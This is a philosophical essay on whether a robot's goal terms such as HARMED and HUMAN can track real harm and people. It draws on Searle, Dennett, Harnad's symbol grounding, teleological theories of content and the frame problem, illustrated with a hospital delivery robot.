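Dennett's favourite example was an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine enters a state we might label "quarter". If a metal slug puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa came from the same coin stock as the American quarter, so a standard machine couldn't tell them apart. The machine's insides haven't changed, but the meaning of its state has, because that depends on what people use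 the machine for. Its new owner wants it to accept balboas, so American quarters now count as slugs.

Believers in intrinsic meaning can agree with all of this and still say that people are different. Dennett tried to answer them with a second story. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to carry their hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for four hundred years, so it must form its own plans. Searle's side has to say that the robot's states have only meaning derived from the sleeper's purposes. Dennett argued that human beings are in the same position, because natural selection built our bodies as vehicles for preserving genes, so if being built to serve something else makes the robot's meaning derived, ours is derived too.

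Genes, however, have no thoughts, so it is hard to see how they could give us meaning. Dennett granted that natural selection represents nothing and foresees nothing, but he held that it can still give an organ or a brain state a function, and therefore a standard of error, much as the Panamanian owner gave one to the drinks machine. A critic may think that the word "derived" has changed its sense, because a book gets its meaning from readers whose thoughts already have meaning. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that, for the contents of thoughts, Dennett's discussion establishes neither that humans lack original meaning nor that there is no such thing.

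I think the critics have the stronger argument, but the hospital doesn't need the dispute to be settled. If Dennett is right, people step around a patient on the floor with only borrowed meaning. Even if he is wrong and people have something the robot lacks, someone still has to show that stepping around patients depends on it.

### From borrowed meaning to bad behaviour

A goal that contains HARMED can produce the behaviour its programmer intended even if HARMED has no intrinsic meaning.

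A thermostat is a counterexample to the general pattern, because it keeps a house warm even though, on Searle's view, it perceives nothing. He notes that people say it "perceives" changes in temperature, and he explains that they talk this way because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". A chess program is a closer match for the robot, since a thermostat has no written goal. The program contains a written definition of checkmate, in symbols whose meaning is entirely borrowed, and such programs have beaten the world champion. Searle never denied that machines like these work. He said that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality".

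They work for different reasons. In chess, the record of moves defines the official position, so a program with the correct record can't be wrong about where a king is. A thermostat depends on a part that responds to the temperature of the air around it, which is usually a good guide to the temperature of the house. If someone puts a lamp underneath, the thermostat switches off the heating even though the bedrooms are cold. The lamp stops the thermostat's states from tracking the temperature the owner cares about, but those states had no more intrinsic meaning before the lamp arrived than after.

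The argument from borrowed meaning therefore needs another premise, that a symbol with only borrowed meaning will fail to track the right things in new situations. This may be true of a particular robot, but the Chinese room can't support it, because Searle stipulated that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Anyone who accepts that his story is possible has accepted that such performance doesn't require understanding.

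Searle made a similar leap in the opposite direction in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. He accepted that a computer can fly aeroplanes or win at chess without being conscious, but held that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us was "not a real danger", because they would have no motivation and no agency. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), which quotes the review at length, Bill Hibbard replied that the danger lies in what the machines do, whether or not they are conscious.

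Searle can be read more charitably. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him telling readers not to fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us". On his definitions this is correct, since nothing without a mind intends anything. But it is not very reassuring, because a machine can do harm without intending it. In his encyclopedia entry, Cole imagines Searle inside a giant robot, following the rule book while the robot smashes much of Tokyo. Searle is not guilty of homicide, because he had no idea what he was doing.

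### Understanding a term and tracking its referent

Understanding, in Searle's sense, is whatever he has for English and lacks for Chinese. It is a different property from *tracking*. HARMED tracks harm if the planner writes HARMED(x) when, and only when, x has come to harm or would do so under the plan it is testing. This has to hold in situations the programmer never thought of, as well as in those used for trials.

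A machine could have either property without the other. In the table below, Ben is on the corridor floor, and all four robots have the same goal and really do pursue it. (A machine might also know what its programmer meant and pursue something else, but that is a different failure.)

| | HARMED tracks harm | HARMED does not track harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot understands "harm"** | It sees Ben and takes the lift. | Its camera has failed and it relies on the clerk's list, which omits Ben. It drives over him. |
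| **The robot does not understand "harm"** | Searle's man sits inside, processing symbols from a working camera. The robot takes the lift. | The original planner finds no HUMAN(BEN) on its list. It drives over him. |

In every row, Ben is safe in the left-hand column and injured in the right-hand one. The robot at the top right is perhaps the more useful case. It may know everything a nurse knows about injuries and may be horrified afterwards, but it had no way of finding out that Ben was there.

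The results in this table depend heavily on the definition of tracking. If a symbol follows harm in every situation and the planner searches properly, good behaviour is close to guaranteed. The table therefore shows what the behaviour depends on, but not that all four kinds of robot can be built. A sceptic may well doubt that the one at the bottom left can be.

### Can a machine track what it does not understand?

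Suppose the programmer has listed falls, burns, cuts and collisions as kinds of harm. The robot then parks its cart against a wall and traps the emergency cord beside a patient who can't stand up. Nothing on the list covers this. A nurse would see the problem at once, even if she had never met this case, because she knows what the cord is for and what might happen to the patient during the night. On this view, understanding produces tracking wherever situations are too varied to list, so the bottom-left robot could exist in a chess game but not in a hospital, and the tempting argument holds after all for robots that work among people.

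This is a serious reason to care about understanding, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese room. The man's rule book produces good answers to any question in Chinese, including questions about the cord. If understanding can be absent without changing any answer, it can't explain why one machine copes with the cord and another doesn't. Cole's entry raises the same difficulty about evolution. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could not have favoured creatures with Searle's kind of understanding over creatures that behaved identically without it.

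A defender could instead count a system as understanding "harm" when it can apply the term correctly to new cases. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued similarly in 2002 that one can inspect a program to see whether it has what it needs to pick out the things a word applies to. Understanding in this sense matters to the patients, but it is nearly the same as tracking, and a machine made of silicon or water pipes could have it.

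On a middle view, Searle's kind of understanding might be unnecessary in principle but still be the only practical route to good judgement about new cases, as wings were once the only practical route to flight. This is a claim about what engineers can build, and the evidence on that has changed since 2001, when the computer scientist Robert Damper could still dismiss the Chinese room because a program able to hold such a conversation was science fiction. Language models can now hold such conversations, and a current model will readily generate an explanation of what is wrong with trapping an emergency cord.

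This has not ended the argument about understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided. Nissani argues in *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) that an unavoidable ambiguity prevents the models from connecting their words to definite concepts, which recalls Putnam's permutations. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that the way the models achieve fluency fatally undermines Searle's argument, but grants that his conclusion might still be true.

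The most telling contribution for a goal system comes from a sceptical paper, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. It argues for its title claim on the ground that LLMs can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, but accepts that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from LLM outputs. So a person can deny that a machine means anything by "harm" and still expect to learn from it what is harmful. The middle position looks weak for questions put in words, though a robot also has to notice the trapped cord without being asked.

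Understanding may still matter to anyone deciding whether to trust the robot. If a new nurse answers a few questions about harm sensibly, the hospital can expect her to be sensible about other cases too, because she learned the word much as everyone else did and worries about the same things. A machine's good record is weaker evidence of how it will handle new cases. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was responding to unconscious cues from his trainer. He got the answers right only when the trainer knew them and stood where the horse could see him. Similarly, HARMED might do well through months of trials because it appears on the list whenever nurses start running, and then fail on the first night that Ben falls with no nurse in the corridor.

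## Harnad's grounding problem and the sensory solution

A HARMED symbol that appears whenever nurses start running responds to events in the hospital, but to the wrong ones. In his 1990 paper, Harnad proposed building symbols up from a machine's sensory input to connect them to the right things.

### The dictionary

Harnad's comparison with learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary has a difficult version and an impossible one. In the difficult version, the learner already speaks another language but has only the dictionary to learn from. Each entry explains one unknown word with several others, so the learner goes from entry to entry without finding out what anything means. Codebreakers and scholars of lost languages sometimes manage something similar, but they start with a language of their own, experience of the world, and good guesses about what the writers probably discussed.

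In the impossible version of Harnad's example, the learner has no first language and must learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Harnad added that a bigger library wouldn't help, even one containing everything ever written in Chinese. He thought a program made purely of symbols was in the same position. If he was right, Cyc's million axioms can't give its symbols meaning. Language models, which learn mostly from text, have since made his claim of impossibility harder to defend.

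Fodor and others standardly replied that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad didn't dispute this, but he thought nearly the whole problem lay in explaining what "in the right way" meant. Many defenders of the reply pictured the mind as a self-contained symbol processor that only needed to be connected to sensors. But a camera in the hospital corridor delivers a grid of brightness values, with no part labeled "Ben". Whatever turns the grid into the entry HUMAN(BEN) has to distinguish people from everything else in the corridor, which is the hard part. Harnad remarked that if the words in the dictionary's definitions already had the right connection to the world, we would hardly need the words they define.

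Harnad also limited his claim in a footnote, where he wrote that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. If an automated dictionary does its job with ungrounded symbols, there is no reason to demand more of it. But he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. The hospital has no interest in theories of the mind, so this suspicion matters more to Ben than Harnad's main argument.

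### From images to symbols

Harnad's solution starts with *discrimination*, the ability to judge whether two things are the same or different, and how different. For this he proposed *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses, such as the many shapes that horses cast on the retina. The system compares two of these copies by laying one over the other and measuring the mismatch, without identifying what either shows. A robot with stored images of the corridor could detect that the floor looks different from yesterday without recognizing that the difference is a man.

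*Identification* is harder, because the system has to give the same name to every horse and withhold it from every mule. Icons are no use for this, since there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Harnad therefore proposed a filter that keeps only the invariant features, which reliably separate members of a category from the nonmembers a system might confuse them with. He called the result a *categorical representation*. A few of these might be innate, but he expected a system to learn most of them and suggested using a neural network to do so. The network receives an icon, produces a name, and adjusts its connections based on feedback about whether the name was correct.

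The features needed to identify something depend on what else is around. In a ward where people are the only tall things that move, "tall and moving" is enough to identify a person, but it stops being enough if the ward gets a wheeled drip stand. Harnad accepted this, and said that a network resolves such confusions only provisionally, based on the sample of alternatives it has encountered. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Saul Kripke, people might first apply the word "gold" to a shiny yellow metal, then discover fool's gold and have to look for better features. "Gold" would still be the right word for what they had been trying to pick out all along. But this assumes that people were trying to pick out something other than shiny yellow stuff, whereas a detector has only its features to go by unless somebody corrects it.

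At this stage the system can respond "horse" to horses, but Harnad regarded such names as an inert list of labels. They become symbols when the system can combine them into descriptions. His example was

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

A system that can already identify horses and stripes can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one, given only the description "striped horse". Harnad held that "zebra" inherits its grounding from "striped" and "horse", and that everything else in a language can inherit grounding in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all".

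Inheritance of grounding can fail in a machine that learns how to combine words as well as what they mean. In *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2025) trained an agent to follow two-word commands such as RED WEST in a small simulated world. Each colour stood for a landmark and each direction for one step away from it. The agent interpreted all six words accurately, with errors of at most a tenth of a step. But on RED WEST, one of two commands out of the eight possible that were left out of its training, it stopped outside the target area. It would have succeeded if it had added its interpretations of the two words. A hand-coded planner that applies the rule for "and" can't make this mistake, which is an advantage of symbolic AI.

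In "The Latent Structure of Dictionaries" (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others estimated how many words a system would have to learn through its senses before definitions could supply the rest. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. They then deleted every word that helps to define nothing else, and repeated this until none were left. About a tenth of the dictionary remained. The definitions of the remaining words run in circles, so the researchers looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every circle. This set was about 1 per cent of the dictionary, or some 500 words out of 50,000.

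This is encouraging, but it assumes the definitions are good enough to pick things out. A white horse behind a fence can satisfy "horse & stripes" without being a zebra. Lexicographers write for readers who already know a great deal, and they tend to rely heavily on that knowledge when defining goal terms. A typical dictionary defines harm as damage or injury, and damage as loss or harm. Somebody has to break that circle by grounding one of these words in something else.

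### A detector for HUMAN

Suppose an engineer trains a detector on pictures of the ward and connects it to the planner, so that HUMAN(x) goes on the list whenever the detector fires. This is a large improvement because Ben no longer depends on a clerk.

The nursing school next door has a training mannequin that blinks and breathes. The detector fires at it, and everyone agrees that this is a mistake. The engineer may be able to fix the mistake by adding a heat sensor or more pictures of mannequins. Harnad's scheme handles this kind of problem well.

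A corpse is a harder case. The engineer can train the detector to include or exclude dead bodies, but somebody has to choose, because the pictures don't determine which choice is right. Even then, the visible features may not be enough to identify a corpse, because in the first minutes after a heart stops, a camera can't show whether doctors will be able to restart it.

Frozen embryos in the fertility clinic never appear in front of the camera. If HUMAN covers them, a robot that unplugs the freezer to charge its own battery has violated its goal. A better camera wouldn't help, because people who disagree about whether an embryo counts as a human being agree about what it looks like. Harnad's scheme can attach a symbol to a category only after people have decided what belongs in it.

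### Why HARMED resists

Some injuries produce characteristic sights or sounds, such as blood, a leg at the wrong angle or a scream. A detector for these would go off constantly in the operating theatre and miss much of what the hospital's staff care about.

One reason is that harm involves a comparison. On a common account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but a camera records only what happened. A surgeon's incision makes a patient bleed but leaves her better off than if her tumour had gone untreated. If the robot delivers insulin two hours late, a patient may be much worse off than if it had arrived on time, although nothing has visibly struck her.

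Harm also depends on the victim's interests. Losing the tip of a finger is worse for a violinist than for most people. A blood transfusion may rescue one patient and seriously wrong another who has refused it on religious grounds, even though the two procedures look the same. Harm can be delayed too. If the cart carries an infection from one ward to the next on Monday, the first fever may appear on Friday, when the cart is no longer in view.

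Critics of theories like Harnad's had argued that many categories have no features common to all their members, the famous example being Wittgenstein's discussion of games. Harnad replied that any category we identify purely by the senses must have such features, or we could not identify it as well as we do. More abstract categories could be symbolic, built out of sensory ones. HARMED would then be like "zebra", defined as something like "worse off than otherwise".

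But the parts of this definition are much harder to ground than horses and stripes. "Worse off" needs a measure of how well a whole life is going. "Otherwise" needs a model that can predict what would have happened without the robot, unlike a simple logical word such as "and". Nothing rules out such a model, and doctors make predictions of this sort every day. But HARMED would then depend on the quality of the predictions and on whoever chose the measure, and the camera would supply only some of the evidence.

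The planner has to predict harm, a difficulty that Harnad's horse example doesn't raise. A detector that fires at injuries would put HARMED(BEN) on the list only after the cart had hit him. While the robot is choosing a route, HARMED comes from the action description, in which a person wrote that using the corridor harms anyone lying there. If the cart later hits a patient who was sitting rather than lying on the floor, a working detector could reveal that the description was wrong, which would help the next patient.

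### Person, mannequin or sensor pattern

HUMAN is the easier term, but even with a well-made HUMAN detector, it is unclear what the symbol means. The simplest theory is that a symbol refers to whatever causes it to appear. Mannequins sometimes cause HUMAN(x) to appear, so on this theory HUMAN means "person or mannequin", and applying it to a mannequin is not a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the theory leaves no room for error, because whatever might count as an error becomes part of the symbol's meaning. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the logical term for "or".

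The *distance problem*, or distality problem, is to explain why the symbol HUMAN(BEN) refers to Ben and not to the pattern on the camera's sensor. Light from Ben reaches the camera and produces the pattern, which then produces the symbol, so every link in this chain is a cause of the symbol. A goal about sensor patterns would be a poor substitute for a goal about people, since anyone can change the patterns by covering the lens.

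One could try to use probabilities to select the right cause. Suppose that 100 people and 20 mannequins pass the camera. A certain sensor pattern appears for 95 of the people and 10 of the mannequins, and the program writes HUMAN(x) exactly when the pattern appears.

| What HUMAN might mean | Chance of it, given the symbol | Chance of the symbol, given it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 95% |
| Person or mannequin | 100% | 88% |
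| Sensor pattern | 100% | 100% |

If we choose the meaning that is most probable when the symbol appears, we can never favor "person" over "person or mannequin", because "A or B" is always at least as probable as "A".

We might instead choose the meaning that makes the symbol most probable. This works better against the mannequins, which bring the average down, so "person" beats "person or mannequin". But the sensor pattern beats both, and again the numbers aren't to blame. A person affects the symbol only through the pattern. Writing *S* for the symbol and *C* for the pattern,

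Pr(*S* | person) = Pr(*S* | *C*) × Pr(*C* | person) + Pr(*S* | no *C*) × Pr(no *C* | person).

This is a weighted average of Pr(*S* | *C*) and the smaller number Pr(*S* | no *C*), so it can't be greater than Pr(*S* | *C*).

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight basic rules of this kind and 240 combinations of them. Some can solve the disjunction problem and others can solve the distance problem, but none can solve both. Their result covers only theories that use just causes and probabilities, so it is a reason to look for a further ingredient rather than give up.

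In 1987, Fodor proposed a solution to the disjunction problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory. Mannequins set off the detector only because they resemble people. If the detector stopped responding to people, it would stop responding to mannequins too, but an engineer could stop it responding to mannequins without changing its response to people. So, on this theory, HUMAN means "person". But the detector's response to people depends in turn on its response to the sensor pattern, so by the same test HUMAN seems to mean the pattern.

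### What the detector is for

Purpose is another candidate for the missing ingredient. A heart that has stopped pumping is still *for* pumping blood, which is why doctors say that it has failed. According to *teleological* theories of content, a symbol likewise refers to what it has the function of responding to, and an error is a failure to perform that function. On most of these theories, a thing's function is whatever selection favoured it for. Selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise.

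Fred Dretske held that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He tested this idea against the case of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards magnetic north and so into mud with little oxygen, which they need because oxygen kills them. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim upwards and die. This is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating low-oxygen mud. If their function is to indicate magnetic north, they worked perfectly. Dretske's account therefore still faces the distance problem, because it doesn't settle whether the magnets represent the magnetic field around the bacteria or the mud farther away.

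Dretske answered in 1986 that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. There is then no fixed list of nearby signals that the state could mean instead. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, which completes the list. Still, Dretske's idea suggests a sensible design for a robot. One with a single camera is in much the same position as the bacteria, but one that also uses heat, sound and the pressure pads in the beds, and can learn to use more, is more plausibly responding to people.

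Ruth Millikan looked instead at how other parts of the organism use the signal. A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This fed the frog's ancestors only when the target was food, so on Millikan's theory the signal that triggers the tongue means "frog food". In the hospital, the planner uses HUMAN(x) to choose routes, and the routes avoid patients only when the symbol matches people. On the same theory, HUMAN means "person", and applying it to the mannequin was a mistake.

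Karen Neander disagreed about the frog. Its visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On Neander's theory the signal means "something small, dark and moving". It refers to the object rather than the light in the frog's eye, because the frog responds to the object by responding to the light, and not the other way round. On the same theory, the robot's HUMAN symbol refers to something out in the corridor, as it should. But the camera responds to shapes, not humanity, so HUMAN would seem to mean "thing with a human shape", and applying it to the mannequin wasn't a mistake. Two leading teleological theories therefore differ on whether the engineer's most ordinary bug is an error in representation.

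Millikan's theory also has odd results. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a pleasant reaction to red. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill each morning to enjoy the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red produces in them means something like "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Millikan accepted this result.

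A manufacturer could similarly give a symbol a meaning it didn't intend. Suppose it keeps whichever version of the detector leads to the fewest accident reports. The surviving versions will be those that match things whose injuries people report, and on a theory like Millikan's, HUMAN might come to mean those things. The term would then exclude a confused patient who never complains, even though the manufacturer only wanted fewer accidents.

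Teleological theories also raise a problem for designed machines in general. They aim to explain where meaning comes from in the first place, so the functions they use can't depend on anybody's intentions. Natural selection satisfies this condition because it involves no intentions. But if an engineer builds a detector to find people, the detector's function, and with it the meaning of HUMAN, derives from the engineer, as with Dennett's drinks machine. Quigley and Maynard point out that a hand-written lexicon may have a history of selection too, if its designers kept it because it improved the system's performance. That gives it a function, but the designers kept it on purpose, so its meaning still derives from their intentions.

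For a goal system this cost is easy to bear, because the programmer *wants* HUMAN to mean what the programmer meant.

### Grounding without help

Some philosophers thought Harnad's solution gave the machine too much help. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposals and judged them by what they called the *zero semantical commitment condition*. Under this condition, a machine may start with sensors, motors and the ability to compute, but it must develop its own meanings. Nobody may build meanings into it or supply them from outside.

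Taddeo and Floridi examined eight strategies, including Harnad's, and concluded that all eight failed. To test Harnad's, they imagined a robot called PERC that learns the category "quadruped animal" with a camera and a neural network. If people train the network on labelled examples, they have supplied the category. If the network looks for patterns without labels, people still have to build in its biases and check whether the patterns it finds make sense. Another system, CLARION, learns from reward and punishment, but a programmer decides what to reward. They argue that letting the machines evolve doesn't help either, because a programmer writes the formula that determines which machines survive.

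Harnad's standard was more lenient. He asked whether the system meets the formal definition of a symbol system, and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it could do all this as well as a person, he was willing to call its meanings intrinsic, though he granted that this didn't guarantee a subjective experience of meaning.

At about the time of the review, Luc Steels and others were having robots invent their own words. In the *guessing game*, which Steels and Paul Vogt used in 1997, two robots look at the same scene. One picks an object, finds a category that separates it from the other objects in view, and utters a word for that category. The other guesses which object the first robot picked and learns whether the guess was right. Over many rounds, the robots adjust their categories and words until they usually succeed. Steels later ran such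 games with colours, and players that started without colour words or colour categories came to share both. In 2008 he published "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?"

Taddeo and Floridi had already rejected Vogt's version, partly because Vogt openly assumed that the robots used their symbols meaningfully. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) also rejected Steels's version, objecting that the robots succeed by a standard that the programmers set and that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". But Müller also argued that nothing could satisfy the zero commitment condition, including the solution that Taddeo and Floridi later proposed in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*.

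Steels is plainly right that robots can connect words to things without a programmer writing the definitions, but it is less clear that this would help the hospital. Robots in a guessing game settle on whatever categories let them tell objects apart in the scenes they happen to see. They might agree on a word for tall things that covers nurses and drip stands but leaves out anyone on the floor, and nothing in the game would count this as a failure.

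The zero commitment condition is even less suitable for a goal term. A robot that satisfied it would have developed all its meanings without guidance from people, so there would be no reason to expect any of them to match the programmer's "human" or "harmed". A programmer writing a goal wants to give the robot outside help with meaning. Taddeo and Floridi's review is still useful to the programmer as a list of where that help comes in, such as the training examples, the rewards and the checks on the output, which are the places to look if HUMAN turns out to mean the wrong thing.

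### Proofs about the limits of grounding

Two papers from 2025 claim to prove mathematically that grounding can never be complete. The earlier one, *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Zhangchi Liu, 2025), models a language as a set of symbols, their definitions, and a starting set of symbols already grounded in experience. A symbol counts as groundable if following its definitions leads to at least one member of the starting set. This standard is generous, since "zebra" would qualify for someone who knows what stripes are but has never come across a horse.

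The main argument is modeled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Liu constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not groundable" and argued that any consistent system must prove it, although the starting set can't ground it. Liu reasoned that if the sentence were groundable, it would be false and the system would prove its negation, contradicting the system's consistency. But a consistent system can prove the negation of a groundable sentence, because whether a sentence is groundable depends on its definitions, not on whether it is true. For example, "Ben is a zebra" is groundable and false, and a consistent system can prove that he isn't one. Liu's sentence may also be groundable and false, so the theorem doesn't follow.

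*An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Liu, 2025) treats a world as a string of bits and defines grounding as compression. A system grounds a world if a program much shorter than the string can reproduce the string when given the system as input. Much of the mathematics is standard. Most strings have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand of any given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, so no fixed system can ground more than a tiny fraction of possible worlds.

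Video of a hospital corridor, however, is not random, and it compresses extremely well because each frame is almost the same as the one before. Compression is also a strange measure of reference, because a program could get nearly all of its compression from the walls and the floor without having any symbol for the man lying there.

Liu also used a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which states that a consistent formal system can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Liu concluded that a learning program can't ground worlds beyond that limit. But finding a pattern in a string means showing that the string is simpler than it looked, and a short program that reproduces the string is enough to show this. Chaitin's theorem prevents a system from proving that no further pattern exists, but a hospital robot never has to prove that.

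Liu argues more convincingly that a program can't deduce the facts of a new situation from its own code, so the information has to come from outside, as it would have had to in Ben's case.

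## The frame problem and what counts as causing harm

Suppose the hospital's engineers have grounded both goal terms perfectly. HUMAN(x) appears on the robot's list for every person in the building and for nothing else, and HARMED(x) appears the moment x comes to harm. The robot still predicts harm from its action descriptions, so it may fail to predict harm that comes through a side effect nobody included in them.

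In the planner's file, for example, calling the lift has only one effect, LIFT-OPEN. But suppose the other lift is out of order and a team two floors down is waiting to take a bleeding patient to surgery. The robot calls the lift to avoid hurting Anna, and the delay harms the patient. HARMED refers to what it should, and it goes on the list as soon as the patient gets worse. The symbol still doesn't *track* harm, because the planner didn't predict the delay.

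The *frame problem* covers two difficulties. The logical frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. The epistemological frame problem is how to tell which of an action's endless consequences are relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved the logical problem, while philosophers still argue about the epistemological one.

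### What an action leaves unchanged

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They were trying to prove, in logic, that a person could look up a telephone number, dial it and get into a conversation. The proof failed because nothing in their axioms ruled out the telephone disappearing while its owner read the phone book. They had to add an assumption that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number.

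Logicians call such assumptions *frame axioms*. Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example that dropping an object doesn't change its colour. Since most actions leave most facts alone, a program with *M* actions and *N* changeable facts needs almost *M* × *N* of these axioms. With 50 actions and 200 facts, it needs nearly 10,000.

Without frame axioms, a robot could never prove that an action meets its safety goal of nobody getting hurt, so if it required such a proof before acting, it would never act. It might be able to prove that Anna is unharmed now and that CALL-LIFT opens the lift, but it could not prove that she is unharmed afterwards, because no axiom rules out the possibility that opening the lift injures her. The same problem arises with switching on a lamp.

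STRIPS avoids this because its update rule leaves unlisted facts unchanged, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It takes little computation and works well when the add and delete lists are complete. But the rule is part of the program's update procedure. Logicians wanted to state it as a general principle so that they could also reason about actions that overlap, have uncertain results or set off further changes.

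Classical logic makes this difficult because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The principle they wanted must allow exceptions. For example, moving a chair doesn't change its colour unless someone moves it into a vat of paint. A logic for such reasoning must let a program conclude that the chair is still red and withdraw that conclusion if it is later given the information about the paint.

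### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy proposed marking the exceptions with a predicate, AB, for "abnormal", and then assuming as few exceptions as the axioms allow. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while and shoots the person. In plain English, their axioms are:

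```
1. ALIVE holds at the start.
2. LOADED holds after any LOAD.
3. If LOADED holds, a SHOOT is abnormal with respect to ALIVE,
   and DEAD holds after it.
4. If a fact holds, and an event is not abnormal with respect
   to that fact, the fact still holds after the event.
```

Reasoning forward in time gives the expected answer. No axiom requires loading to be abnormal with respect to ALIVE, so by axiom 4 the person is still alive after the gun is loaded. By axiom 2, the gun is now loaded. No axiom requires waiting to be abnormal either, so the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded when the shot is fired. By axiom 3, the person is then dead, which requires one abnormality.

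But the logic doesn't favor working forward, so we can instead start at the end and assume that the shooting is *not* abnormal with respect to ALIVE. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. By axiom 2, it was loaded before the wait. So the waiting must have been abnormal with respect to LOADED, and the gun somehow became unloaded. The person survives, again with one abnormality.

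| | Expected story | Unwanted story |
|---|---|---|
| After LOAD | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After WAIT | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After SHOOT | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | SHOOT, for ALIVE | WAIT, for LOADED |

Each of the two stories has one abnormality, and no story can have fewer. If nothing were abnormal, the gun would stay loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 would then make the shooting abnormal. Only what is true in both stories follows from the logic, so it implies only that the person is either alive or dead after the shot.

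Hanks and McDermott got the same tie in two other logics of this kind, one of which McDermott had helped to invent. They noted that people seem to prefer the story in which exceptions happen as late as possible, a preference that Yoav Shoham built into a new logic. But they pointed out that this preference isn't always right. If several years pass between the loading and the shooting, it is reasonable to doubt that the gun is still loaded. Their deeper complaint was that researchers now had to work out the right conclusions first and then look for an axiom that produced them.

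A planner with the robot's goal would have to break this tie, and the obvious ways are bad. If it rejects every plan that leads to harm in at least one minimal story, it will reject plans that are dangerous only if equipment changes state for no reason. If it instead accepts every plan that is harmless in at least one minimal story, it will accept shooting a patient with a loaded gun.

### Reiter's solution

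In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a solution that needs no minimising at the time of reasoning. It uses one *successor-state axiom* for each changeable fact, covering everything that can make the fact true and everything that can make it false. For a fact *F* and an action *a*, the pattern is

*F* holds after *a* if and only if *a* makes *F* true, or *F* held before and *a* does not make *F* false.

The shooting story needs two of these axioms:

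LOADED holds after *a* if and only if *a* is LOAD, or LOADED held before;

ALIVE holds after action *a* if and only if ALIVE held before *a* and *a* was not a SHOOT performed while LOADED held.

After LOAD, the gun is loaded. WAIT isn't LOAD, so the gun is loaded after WAIT if and only if it was loaded before, which it was. The axiom for LOADED doesn't allow the gun to become unloaded on its own. The gun is therefore still loaded when SHOOT occurs, so ALIVE is false afterwards.

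This approach requires far fewer axioms. The program with 50 actions and 200 facts needs 200 successor-state axioms, 50 axioms specifying when each action is possible, and some routine ones to distinguish actions with different names. Reiter's basic version leaves out indirect effects, but later work added them. Planning researchers now seldom regard the logical frame problem as an obstacle.

The robot's goal needs a successor-state axiom for HARMED. With the actions in the original file, it would be:

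HARMED(x) holds after *a* if and only if *a* is VIA-CORRIDOR and x was lying in the corridor, or HARMED(x) held before.

Because this axiom says "if and only if", it makes driving through an occupied corridor the only way anyone can come to harm. From it, the robot can prove that calling the lift harms no one. If the programmer adds an action for parking the cart and leaves the axiom unchanged, the robot can also prove that parking on a patient's emergency cord is harmless. Reiter's axioms let the robot prove that actions are safe, which it couldn't do without frame axioms, but they also let it prove that a dangerous action is safe if nobody thought of the danger.

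This hardly matters for LOADED, because there are only a few ways to load a gun and an expert could list them. But people can come to harm in far more ways than anybody has listed. Reiter answered McCarthy and Hayes's question of how to get from an action's effects to everything it leaves unchanged, but his solution takes those effects as given.

### The bomb on the wagon

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduced philosophers to the wider difficulty with a story about three robots. One of them, R1, has its spare battery in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it blows R1 up. R1 had the bomb's location in its memory but never inferred that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

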